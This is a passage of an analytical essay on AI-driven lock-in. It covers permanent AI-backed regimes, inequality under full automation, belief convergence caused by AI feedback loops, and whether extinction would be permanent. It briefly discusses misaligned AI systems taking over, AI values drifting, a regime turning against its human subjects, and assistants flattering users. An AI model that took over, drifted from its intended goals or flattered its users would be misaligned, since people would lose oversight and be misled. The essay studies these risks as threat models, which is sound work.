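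Constant surveillance would also become affordable. Finnveden and his co-authors consider the extreme case of one human-level AI watching each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that probably matched a human brain's, or about $88,000 a year to watch one person constantly. But computing has historically become 6 to 300 times cheaper each decade. If that continued, the same surveillance would cost about $300 to $15,000 a year after ten years. They doubt that a dominant regime would need to go so far. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival army, and from leaving for parts of space outside its control.

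Rulers might no longer have to hand over power. Medicine could stop ageing, or a ruler could create an AI that closely imitates their mind. MacAskill imagines Stalin doing this in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers who still chose to die could design their successors. Most new minds would probably be AIs, whose makers could choose their preferences, and parents might eventually be able to choose their children's. A dictatorship could then do without secret police, because its citizens would sincerely approve of it. Rulers might also alter their own minds so that no later argument could change a religious or political belief.

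New technology would stop unsettling the political order at technological maturity, when people had nothing important left to invent. A regime might be safe from new technology well before then. Finnveden and his co-authors think it implausible that a new invention would help a powerless group overtake a regime that already has far more loyal AI systems than anyone else. This argument is weaker against a single destructive discovery, such as a computer attack that works against every copy of the regime's AI, and they name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty.

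MacAskill argues that political power could become permanent even if no single government ruled the world and foreign enemies remained. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, several regimes could last side by side. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until better weapons were invented, but at technological maturity there would be no better weapons left to invent. Rival governments could also sign a treaty and build all their armies to enforce it, if each side could inspect the other's AI well enough to trust it.

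A permanent political order need not be a tyranny. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that a regime could make revolution impossible while letting its people change the system by voting. The same tools could permanently protect either democratic elections or a dictator's rule.

### Lock-in escape velocity

Rulers would not need all these technologies at the start. Earlier rulers could seldom turn a secure decade into a secure century, but rulers with AI might reach MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity, where each period of secure rule helps them secure a longer one.

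An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that a regime rules for successive periods, the first lasting ten years and each later one twice as long as the one before, and that it has a 10% chance of falling during each period. Seventeen periods would add up to about 1.3 million years, and the regime would have about a 17% chance of surviving them all. If it instead faced a 10% risk every ten years, its chance of lasting that long would be practically zero. The result depends heavily on the risk per period. The chance of surviving all seventeen is about 42% with a 5% risk and 0.2% with a 30% risk.

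In this example, the regime is as likely to fall in its first ten years as in all of its seventeenth spell, which lasts about 655,000 years. Its opponents would therefore have by far their best chance per year at the beginning, when the regime might not look permanent and its rulers might not even intend it to be.

Finnveden and his co-authors give several reasons why rulers might start this process without planning to rule forever. They could spread the cost over time, improve the technology as they went, and decide later which values to make permanent. They might also have a more immediate motive. If AGI makes technology and politics change much faster, wars and shifts of power that once took centuries might happen within a ruler's lifetime. A ruler who only wanted to die peacefully in office would then need a government far more stable than any today. Once that government existed, making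 it even more stable might take few extra resources.

### The claim that a regime could last millions of years

*AGI and Lock-in* makes the most detailed case that AI could make political power permanent. Its main claim is that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an AGI-based institution and gave it the power to defend itself, the institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

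The claim assumes that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and that someone has solved the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Finnveden and his co-authors think a regime would need to solve only a fairly easy version of this problem. It could use human-level systems and take as long as it liked to test them, because it could stop anyone else from running more powerful ones. If nobody solves the problem in time, they expect AI systems with the wrong goals to take over, which would also end ordinary politics.

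Natural disasters would rarely threaten such an institution. Ord has estimated the natural existential risk to humanity at about 1 in 10,000 this century, and machines could survive much of what might kill us. An asteroid or a supervolcano does most of its worldwide damage by filling the air with dust that blocks the Sun for a few years, but AI systems could run on nuclear power in the meantime. Over billions of years, the Sun would force the institution to leave Earth, and it might also meet a stronger alien civilisation.

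Finnveden and his co-authors are most confident that a regime could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so even if it stopped all economic and technological change. Alien civilisations aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. But they admit they cannot identify and rule out every way in which an AI's values might drift.

They focus on what would be feasible and spend little time on how likely anyone is to do it. They acknowledge that the future might depend much less on who holds power early on if hardly anyone would build an institution they couldn't later change, or if most people would reach similar values after long enough reflection. They also acknowledge that extreme stability might not take great effort. Values might settle by default if people stop dying, stop inventing things and can easily give AI any goal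 they like.

MacAskill goes further and thinks lasting lock-in is fairly likely. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity. He bases this estimate on judgement rather than a model. His best evidence is how often rulers have tried to entrench themselves. For example, Pope Innocent III had about 200,000 Cathars killed in southern France, and Catharism had vanished from Europe by 1350. Such attempts are good reason to expect that someone would try to make their rule permanent, but there is no historical example of anyone succeeding. The likelihood of lock-in therefore depends heavily on whether AGI arrives and transforms society quickly, which the normal-technology view denies.

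### What existing AI has done for autocrats

The best measurements so far concern facial recognition in China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected reports of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They compared these with nearly three million government contracts, including about 28,000 between facial-recognition firms and police or other security agencies. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of variation), local agencies' purchases of the technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter.

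Security agencies buy more AI where they have had trouble, so simply comparing places with more and less AI wouldn't show whether the purchases worked. Beraja and his colleagues used the weather instead. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, some kinds of local weather make local protests more likely. The same conditions led to less unrest where agencies had already bought more AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by half.

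Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought. This makes it less likely that the result arose simply because well-run places had both more AI and fewer protests. The figure of a quarter is imprecise, though, and in two of the four versions of the analysis it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The purchases also helped the industry. In the two years after a firm won its first security contract from a place with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can strengthen each other. This is a modest real-world example of the feedback that lock-in escape velocity requires, but they explicitly don't claim that China's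 political stability rests mainly on AI.

A rough calculation shows how far this effect is from making a regime permanent. If a typical autocracy lasts 14 years, a third of its risk of falling comes from popular unrest, and AI cuts that part by between a quarter and a half, the regime would last about 15 to 17 years. The one-third figure is invented, and an effect on local protests may not carry over to revolutions. Still, even if AI removed the danger from unrest entirely, the regime would last only 21 years unless the other risks fell too. The Chinese data covered seven years in which the national government was never close to falling, and they contain no information about coups or splits among its leaders. They also can't show what would happen if machines replaced the police, because humans still ran the system and made the arrests.

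More recent work describes wider uses of AI but does not measure how they affect a regime's survival. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) emphasises how far AI has cut the cost and labour of mass surveillance, and notes that the technology is spreading to countries that have not historically been authoritarian. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes how OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. The users had also drafted promotional material about passing the tool's results to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests abroad. Cheaper surveillance gives rulers one of the tools they would need for permanent rule, but they still depend on people to use it.

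### Reasons to doubt that rule could be permanent

An AI system that governs for a million years has to keep learning, and learning may change what it values. Human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions that new experiences can alter, and an AGI's values might be similar. Its goals might also refer to concepts whose meaning changes. For example, an AI that must "preserve democracy" may eventually have to decide whether digital copies of a person get one vote each.

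Finnveden and his co-authors reply that a regime could keep restoring its AI systems to an earlier state and have less experienced copies supervise the more experienced ones. For a hard decision, it could start many copies of the original, describe the situation differently to each, and see whether they agree. These methods work best against random drift. If all the copies share a weakness, they may all drift in the same direction, and a majority vote will confirm the mistake. The regime could reduce this danger, and might survive, by forbidding any line of thought that makes its systems disagree or by halting philosophy altogether, but it would then be refusing to find out whether its values made sense.

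The economist Robin Hanson, who has written a response to MacAskill on value lock-in, expects minds and organisations to become rigid as they age, much as complex software becomes so brittle after repeated adaptation to new conditions that programmers have to replace it. A regime could reload a fresh copy of its original AI, but the copy would have no information about the world it was supposed to govern, and updating it would bring back the problem of drift. The regime could avoid this by keeping the world from changing, which is why Finnveden and his co-authors put so much weight on stagnation. To do that, it would need to control the whole world, since a country that stopped developing while its rivals continued would probably lose to them.

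Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because advanced technology might fix the shape of civilisation for a very long time. In a 2021 follow-up, he called lock-in a weak point of the argument. One reason to agree is that rulers might still compete for power even if they never aged and had good technology and perfect information.

Rivalry could prevent lock-in at the start. A dictator needs generals, officials and engineers to help build and deploy the machines that would replace them, and each has reason to fear being dispensable afterwards. They may refuse to help, or try to make the machines loyal to themselves. Copying the dictator's brain might not prevent rivalry. Human goals are partly selfish, so Finnveden and his co-authors warn that the copies could end up in conflict, each pursuing its own happiness.

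The main reply to the view that elite rivalry would prevent lock-in is that rivals can bargain. They could build AI systems to enforce a compromise, which all of them might prefer to continual fighting. Such a deal would end the struggle without giving anyone total power, but it could still exclude everyone who wasn't party to it. The reply is convincing only if each party can verify what the AI will do and nobody expects to win outright by waiting. Elite rivalry is therefore a better reason to doubt that lock-in would happen quickly than to doubt that it could happen at all. It also suggests that opponents should act while a regime still needs its rivals, because that is when rivals have the most power to obstruct it.

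If AI did all the work and fighting, a permanent regime might also have no need for its subjects. Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that it could in principle replace the whole population with loyal AI systems. Lock-in would then lead to human extinction, and it would make little sense to rank the two as separate risks. But they regard replacing everyone as far more extreme than stability would require, because watching everyone would take only a small part of a rich economy's output. Human rulers would presumably also want to keep themselves, and probably at least some other people, alive.

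Keeping humans alive would take few resources, which removes one motive for getting rid of them, but even a small remaining risk matters over such long periods. Suppose a regime lasts a million years on average, but has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of turning against the humans under its control. Humans would then survive under it for about 10,000 years on average. For them to last as long as the regime, keeping them alive would have to be one of the goals it preserves. The methods that could protect a constitution could also protect this goal, but only if whoever founded the regime had included it.

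## Whether inequality or a uniform culture could become permanent

Inequality or a uniform culture might become permanent even if no dictatorship did, because a dictatorship would need someone to keep defending it, whereas they might not. Markets can widen the gap between rich and poor without anyone intending it, and a culture can lose its variety in a similar way.

### How inequality could sustain itself

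In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute heavily or something like a large war destroys fortunes. The rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, agree with most economists that Piketty was probably wrong about the past, but they think AI will make his argument true.

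Piketty's argument failed in the past because capital needs workers. A person with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so when the rich pile up capital, the return on each unit falls and wages rise. Economists measure how easily firms can replace workers with capital by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is constant and technology doesn't change, then

$$\frac{\text{capital income}}{\text{wages}} \propto \left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

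where $K$ is the amount of capital and $L$ the amount of labour. The table shows what happens to capital's share of income if it starts at one third. The values of $\sigma$ are illustrative.

| $\sigma$ | Capital's share after capital per worker grows tenfold | After it grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 94% |
| 5 | 76% | 99% |

Most estimates put $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, below one. Labour-saving inventions have kept creating new uses for capital, so its share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40% instead of collapsing. Trammell and Patel expect $\sigma$ to rise above one under full automation, when machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, without human help. Adding robots would then remain useful however many there already were, and nearly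 all income would go to their owners.

Wealth is already much more concentrated than income. On the Gini index, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, the United States scores 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest national income score on record is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. Trammell and Patel imagine a fully automated economy settling at about 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks.

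But the rich would probably go on saving more and earning more, so the gap would keep widening. If two families start equally rich and one fortune grows one percentage point faster each year, it will be 2.7 times as large as the other after a century and about 22,000 times as large after a thousand years. Part of the difference in returns comes from private companies, which most people can't invest in. These companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

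People without wealth would also lose their ways of getting it. Today they can save from their wages or start a company, and new fortunes regularly overtake old ones. Trammell and Patel expect this "wealth churn" to end once the entrepreneurs are machines that rich families own and bequeath. A family that spent its fortune could never earn it back. Poor countries would face the same problem, since they have mostly caught up with rich ones by giving their workers better equipment. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, hoped that faster growth would reduce poverty, as it has in developing countries, but that is less likely if growth no longer depends on poor people's labour.

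Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that labour's share would fall to zero only under one of two extreme assumptions, that machines replace people perfectly in every task or that capital keeps growing forever. For capital to keep growing, its return after depreciation must stay above the 3% to 5% a year that savers require to postpone spending, no matter how much capital already exists. Rapid progress makes this harder by making last year's machines obsolete. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that the graphics processors used for AI depreciate by 30% a year, so an investor who wanted 4% would need a gross return of about 34%. Albrecht thinks capital's share might stop at 60% or 70%.

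Whether workers receive 5% of all income or none makes little difference to the level of inequality. It matters more to whether the inequality becomes permanent, because people who earn wages can save, go on strike and recover from a loss.

### Bargaining power without work

Being needed gives workers wages and, Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, much of their political influence. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites gave up some wealth and power partly because they feared riots and strikes. They also paid for schools and hospitals because they needed skilled, healthy workers. Even a feudal lord depended on peasants to grow his food. If AI and robots could do all the work and put down any revolt, the rich would no longer have either of these reasons to share.

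Redistribution would also become harder to finance. Income tax receipts would fall just as more people needed benefits, so governments would have to bargain with AI companies for revenue, and the companies would gain a say in how to spend it. Some owners might leave the market. In Carvalho's example, a family that owns a car factory converts it to make robots, which grow the family's food and cook its meals. The family no longer sells cars or pays staff, so there are no transactions to tax.

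Another feedback loop, the loss of human skills, would make recovery harder. When an AI system for writing computer code improved from beating half of human competitors to beating 85%, students had less reason to learn to code. As fewer people learn a skill, AI overtakes more of them, firms automate more of the work, and the next generation has fewer teachers and role models. A society that later wanted its workers to regain bargaining power might find that they no longer had the skills.

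Carvalho presents this as a worst case, not a forecast. Part of this scenario depends on a few companies controlling the best AI, which cheap and widely available models would make less likely. The loss of bargaining power doesn't depend on that, since workers would be just as dispensable if everyone could buy the machines.

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about redistribution as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work, and voters tend to think inherited wealth is less deserved than wages. They disagree with Carvalho mainly about whether people can keep political power once nobody needs their labour. Some of Carvalho's own evidence suggests they can. In the United States, poverty among old people fell from 30% to 13% between 1967 and 2000, entirely because of higher Social Security benefits, and Carvalho doubts that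 any government could now abolish the programme. Retired people have kept these benefits by voting, though they do little paid work. But they live among workers who expect to retire one day, and the owners of a robot economy would have no such expectation.

Trammell and Patel also suggest that people could keep some power through the capacity for destruction, which AI may give to many of them. That capacity seems a poor foundation for democracy. A commenter on their essay replied that an engineered virus would threaten humans more than it would threaten a state run by machines, and that a government would have good reason to shrink or confine a population that could blackmail it.

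### What could reverse inequality

Extreme inequality has ended before. According to Project Syndicate's *Piketty vs. Piketty*, the rich in Europe and North America had mostly inherited their wealth and dominated politics before the First World War, which was much less true in the decades after the Second. Piketty's later work, which he discusses in Chicago Booth Review's *Thomas Piketty on Creating a More Equal Society* (2022), documents how the world has become more equal since the late eighteenth century. These examples show that the rich can lose control of politics, but they come from a time when employers still needed workers.

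Trammell and Patel think a high, progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep wealth and pre-tax income from becoming extremely unequal. But capital can move. Suppose an investor owns equal amounts of capital in two countries and one of them raises its tax. The existing factories stay, but the investor makes all new investments in the other country. At a 5% return, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country in a little over eight years. At the 100% return that a robot economy might offer, this would take less than a year. Carvalho notes that when France raised its top income tax rates in 2013, high earners left, the tax raised little, and the government dropped it in 2014.

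Governments can sometimes cooperate or force others to cooperate. The United States ended Swiss banking secrecy with a 2010 law threatening a 30% tax on payments to foreign banks that failed to report American account holders. But tax havens are easy to threaten today because their economies are small. If growth depended only on capital, the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow all the others combined.

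Taxing land and natural resources would avoid this problem, because their owners can't move them abroad. But such taxes can't raise more than the resources earn, about 5% of world income. Albrecht adds that as long as workers still contribute to production, taxing capital hurts them too, because less investment lowers wages. Taxing capital too early could therefore harm the people the tax is supposed to protect.

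A single redistribution would not keep wealth equal. If a government divided all wealth equally among 100 households, and one household's wealth then grew five percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, that household would own half of everything after about 92 years. Inequality can therefore be easy to reverse at any given moment and still be present for most of the future, because it keeps coming back.

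A state could go further and expropriate the owners. Trammell and Patel point out that public ownership would no longer require central planning, because AI entrepreneurs could compete using the state's capital. Citizens would receive equal incomes, but whoever controlled the state would control the entire economy, and that concentration of power could make the regime permanent.

Dividing estates among heirs works more slowly. If each share of a fortune is split between two heirs every 30 years, the fortune has to grow about 2.3 percentage points a year faster than average wealth for each heir to be as rich, relative to the average, as the original owner. Owners can avoid division by leaving money in trusts that limit what heirs may spend, and owners who never die would not need to divide their estates. But the law can undo such arrangements. Entails, which kept estates within a family for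 generations, were once common in Western countries, and most of these countries abolished them one to two centuries ago.

Old owners might also lose out to newcomers. Millidge, in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, observes that landed aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution owning most of the capital and controlling politics, but lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years, often peacefully. The new wealth came from factories and railways, and landowners didn't know which ones would succeed. Most of the growth went to new firms whose founders understood the business better than any outside investor. If the old owners' share of the economy shrinks by 1% in each round of growth, half of it is gone after 69 rounds, and if it shrinks by half each time, less than 1% remains after seven.

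Some commenters objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, while others replied that most of the old landowning class has disappeared. A bigger problem with applying Millidge's argument to inequality among people is that it is about humans as a group losing their share of wealth to AI systems. If people own those systems, the gains go to their owners, and the turnover in wealth that ruined the aristocracy stops. If the systems own themselves, they may end up with all the capital even if everyone respects human property rights, as Zvi notes in *Dos Capital*, and poor people would gain nothing from that.

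Displacing old owners doesn't necessarily reduce inequality either. The industrialists who overtook the landlords became very rich too. The gap between rich and poor may last a long time even if particular fortunes don't, just as autocracy can outlast any particular autocrat.

### Whether inequality could outlast political change

How long extreme inequality lasts depends on how often reformers win enough power to tax or expropriate the owners. If they have a one in 50 chance each year, it lasts 50 years on average. For it to last an average of a million years, their chance would have to be one in a million each year, which would mean the political system was already locked in.

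The main exception would be a world where no government is permanent but all of them compete for capital. Each might prefer a common tax, yet each would gain by undercutting the others. Inequality could then survive many elections and revolutions, because any country that tried to end it alone would lose capital to the others. Permanent inequality would require this competition never to stop, but it would not require a conspiracy or a dictator. A treaty could end the competition, especially if AI made cheating easy to detect, and so could one country becoming strong enough to impose a tax on the rest.

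Owners who moved their capital into space, beyond the reach of any government, would have to defend it themselves. People who can defend a star system against everyone else have political power, whether or not they call themselves a government.

Inequality is therefore not irreversible in itself, though it may return whenever people stop correcting it. But a family without capital in an automated economy could not escape its position on its own, even if its society could change the rules the next year.

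### How AI could make beliefs converge

Language models learn from what people write and how people rate their answers. People then adopt some of the models' ideas and write text that later models learn from. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this loop can reduce the diversity of beliefs until a whole population is stuck with a false one. They define lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief.

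In their mathematical model, one AI advises $N-1$ people who are all estimating the same unknown number. In each round, everyone makes their own noisy measurement. The AI combines everyone's current estimates and announces the result, which the people use to update their estimates. The AI gives each person's evidence a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the AI's evidence a weight of $\lambda_2$. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's evidence as much as one's own, and 0.1 means treating it as having a tenth of its stated strength.

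The people make one mistake, which is to treat the AI's answer as independent evidence when it already contains their own earlier estimates. They count that evidence twice and become too confident. The AI learns from their confidence and passes it on to everyone else. Each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$, so the threshold for lock-in is

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 = 1.$$

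If the product is 0.9, the weight of an early error shrinks to about 1/38,000 of its original size after 100 trips, and new measurements correct it. At 1.1, the weight grows about 14,000-fold, and new measurements can't correct the error. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each of three values of the product. The group converged on the truth at 0.9, moved towards it but became overconfident at 1.0, and settled on a false value every time at 1.1.

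With 100 people, the threshold is only $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 0.1$, which seems easy to exceed. But millions of users would not necessarily exceed it, because people tend to give each individual less weight as a group grows.

The lock-in in this model lasts only while trust stays high enough. Everyone keeps making measurements, and their private estimates keep improving even while the shared belief is wrong. If people cut their trust enough to bring the product below one, the model's equations imply that the old error would fade and the group would eventually find the truth. The model neither requires nor rules out such a cut.

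Qiu and colleagues also used a language model to simulate the opinions of 100 people on four topics from a Reddit debating forum. Each simulated person repeatedly consulted an authority that was secretly summarising the group's views. Opinions converged, usually near one extreme. But the simulated people had instructions about how much to trust the authority and received no new evidence from outside, so the experiment left out much of what changes people's minds.

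The real-world data are harder to interpret. They cover 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the diversity of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. This diversity fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version of a model replaced the old one. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other influences, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

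This is some evidence that the loop exists, but not that the effect is permanent. The data cover only a year and record what people typed into a chatbot, which may differ from what they believe. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and don't know why diversity dropped when it did.

### When lock-in means slow change

Personal assistants might hold people back in a different way, by anchoring each user to their own past. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled users whose assistants learn their values and then pull them back towards what they used to value. Meanwhile, the values that would suit society's circumstances keep changing. If they change at a steady speed, the user lags behind by

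$$\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}\ \text{steps},$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's pull, $\lambda$ is how quickly it updates its picture of the user, and $w$ is how quickly the user learns from circumstances.

With the model's default settings, the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 for someone whose assistant has no influence. Making the pull five times stronger increases the lag to 120 steps, but if the assistant also updates five times faster, the lag returns to 40. Flattery from the assistant makes the problem worse because users don't notice that its picture of them is out of date and keep relying on it.

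Tomašev and colleagues describe this as a risk of value lock-in. In one simulation, a sudden change in circumstances left users with strongly anchored assistants stuck with unsuitable values for the rest of the run. But the run lasted only 150 steps, and according to the paper's equations for a single user, with a strong pull and otherwise default settings, the gap between the user's values and suitable ones should shrink by nearly two thirds about every 130 steps. The model is therefore better evidence for slow change than for permanence.

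In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about people who stop checking what AI tells them. Each person saves time by accepting an answer unchecked, but if everyone does so, shared standards of evidence decline and everyone is worse off. Hila calls this sociotechnical lock-in, yet describes such states as "metastable", meaning they persist until conditions change enough to disturb them. For example, users might lose trust after repeated errors, or institutions might require checks.

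In all three models, people could still change course, but it is unclear whether they would. A government that controlled the AI systems could stop them, but the uniform culture would then last because the government stayed in power.

### What people could rebuild

An unpopular belief can spread again if someone still holds it or can read about it. After the Western Roman Empire fell, literacy declined sharply in Europe. Carvalho notes that even Charlemagne, who ruled much of the continent around 800, was at best semiliterate. Literacy recovered partly because some communities had kept reading and copying books.

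Carvalho thinks colonial rule is the closest precedent for what AI might do. Under it, many indigenous societies could no longer continue forms of work, ritual and communal life that they had practised for thousands of years. Their descendants can rebuild some of these where elders or good records survive, but otherwise the loss is permanent, even if governments or attitudes later change.

Some languages can be recovered more fully than others after people stop speaking them. Hebrew had no native speakers for many centuries, but people continued to pray, study and write in it, and in the late nineteenth century they began to revive it as an everyday language. Modern Hebrew descends from the ancient language but isn't identical to it. Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, survives on many objects, but nobody can read it. A language with neither speakers nor records is lost completely,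 and people may not know that it existed.

A uniform culture can become varied again, though this does not bring back the particular traditions that were lost. Latin replaced many local languages across much of Europe, then broke up into French, Spanish, Romanian and others, none of which restored the languages Latin had replaced. AI might slow such divergence by keeping everyone in contact with the same few models, but even a world with one language could develop new ones if some communities became isolated.

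The death of a language is a unique loss in Sunstein's sense. Option value applies to variety in general, which helps people notice mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues cite a theorem that the squared error of a group's average guess equals the average squared error of its members' guesses minus the variance of those guesses. If the right answer is 100 and two people guess 90 and 110, their average is right. If both guess 110, their average is off by 10, although each person's guess is off by 10 in both cases. New differences of opinion serve this purpose as well as the old ones.

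### How strong the case for permanence is

The argument for permanence is stronger for political power than for inequality or a uniform culture, because AI might remove each of the main causes that ended earlier regimes, and rulers would have the motive and the means to block change. But this argument depends on AI that nobody has built yet.

Inequality comes second. Compounding returns could widen it indefinitely, and people without wages might be unable to escape it on their own. But permanent inequality needs most of the same technology as permanent rule, and governments would also have to keep failing to tax or expropriate the owners. Unless competition between countries prevents redistribution forever, extreme inequality can't outlast the political system that protects it.

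The case for permanence is weakest for a uniform culture. In the models, people could recover if they trusted AI less or if AI learned faster, and the best usage data cover a single year. New cultural differences can also develop without anyone's permission, whereas redistribution needs a government. The death of an unrecorded language or tradition is more certain to be permanent than any regime, because nobody has to enforce it, but each such loss removes only one part of human culture and leaves people free to create others.

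## How permanent extinction and AI takeover would be

Extinction is final for everyone who dies and for *Homo sapiens*, which would not evolve a second time. But people who prioritize preventing extinction usually also care about what later generations could have achieved over millions of years, and that loss is permanent only if nothing else takes humanity's place.

### The replacement argument

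In his Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that another civilisation would probably replace ours if humans went extinct. If most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would become intelligent enough to rebuild civilisation before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Preventing extinction would then mainly affect who occupies the region, and MacAskill suggests that preventing it might be worth, for example, 75% less than it seems.

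He doesn't show how he reached that figure, but it follows from his two probabilities if one rounds the first down to 50%. Let $p$ be the chance that another species replaces humanity, $q$ the chance that aliens do so if no species does, and $v$ the value of the replacement as a fraction of the value of a human future. The chance that nobody fills the gap is $(1-p)(1-q)$, which here is 25%. The share of its apparent value that preventing extinction keeps is

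$$1 - v\,[1-(1-p)(1-q)].$$

With $v = 1$ this also comes to 25%, so replacement removes the other 75%. MacAskill gets $v = 1$ from a principle of indifference. If nobody can predict how good distant civilisations will be, there is no reason to expect aliens to do worse than humans. The first row of the table uses his figures, and the other rows use illustrative ones.

| Another species replaces humanity | Aliens do, if no species does | Value of the replacement, relative to a human future | Value that preventing extinction keeps |
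|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | the same | 25% |
| 10% | 50% | the same | 45% |
| 10% | 15% | the same | 77% |
| 50% | 50% | half | 63% |
| 50% | 50% | none | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | one and a half times | −13% |

In the last row, preventing extinction does harm, because humans take up room that a better civilisation would have used. With MacAskill's probabilities, this happens whenever the replacement would be more than a third better than a human future. To conclude that preventing extinction does good, one must therefore believe both that a human future would be good and that the alternatives would not be much better.

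Riche gets the same 75% from a different calculation in *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring*. He estimates that other civilisations would eventually take over 84% of the resources that humanity would have used, and would produce about 90% as much value with them. The agreement is mostly a coincidence, because Riche counts only aliens, describes the 90% as a speculative guess, and gets the 84% by assuming that people's choices also determine what their exact copies elsewhere in the universe do.

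### Whether intelligence would evolve again

Intelligent life took about four billion years to appear on Earth, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet too hot for complex life in about another billion. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that if intelligence usually evolved quickly, humans should have found themselves on a much younger planet. He concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, because evolution has to get through one or more very unlikely "hard steps". On this view, most planets never produce intelligent life, and on the few that do, it tends to appear near the end of the time available.

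In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) built a statistical model of four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. The model combined the dates of these transitions with the fact that all four had to happen for anyone to be around to study them. It put over 99% probability on transition rates so low that a planet like Earth would have less than a 1% chance of ever producing intelligence.

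That result is about planets that start with no life. A pandemic that killed only humans would leave the Earth with complex cells, animals and primates, so only the final transition would have to happen again. If that transition takes $\beta$ billion years on average, the chance that it happens within the next billion years is $1-e^{-1/\beta}$. This is 63% if the average is one billion years, 10% if it is ten billion and 0.1% if it is a trillion. MacAskill's estimate of more than 50% is right only if the average is under about 1.4 billion years.

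The fossil record provides little evidence about which of these is correct. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues tried a version of their model in which intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates lived on land, about 340 million years ago. This made faster rates more likely, but over 60% of the probability still fell on rates that give a planet less than a one in a trillion chance of intelligence. Much of this pessimism comes from the range of waiting times they allowed at the start, because the data can't distinguish a long average wait from an extremely long one. But a more hopeful answer also needs a strong assumption. In their three-transition model, they would have had to rule out any average wait above about 40 billion years to get even a 10% probability that a planet like Earth has a better than 10% chance of intelligence.

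Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that there were any hard steps. Humans may have appeared late simply because the Earth was not habitable for them earlier, for example because the air had too little oxygen. They also argue that a development can look unique because the first organisms to achieve it prevented others from doing so. Crows use tools, octopuses are highly intelligent, and several human-like species once lived alongside our own. *Homo sapiens* may have "pulled up the ladder" by taking over the niche and driving the other human-like species to extinction. If so, the lack of a second technological species doesn't show that the step is hard, and human extinction would remove the main obstacle to it. They offer this as a testable alternative and don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps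 model.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen is more pessimistic. In Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written debate, he found it reasonably plausible that evolution does not tend to produce cultures that accumulate technology. Many lineages have evolved eyes independently, but only one has built up technology over generations. Mogensen therefore suggested that an engineered pandemic may be the main way intelligent life from Earth could end for good, even though it would leave most other species unharmed.

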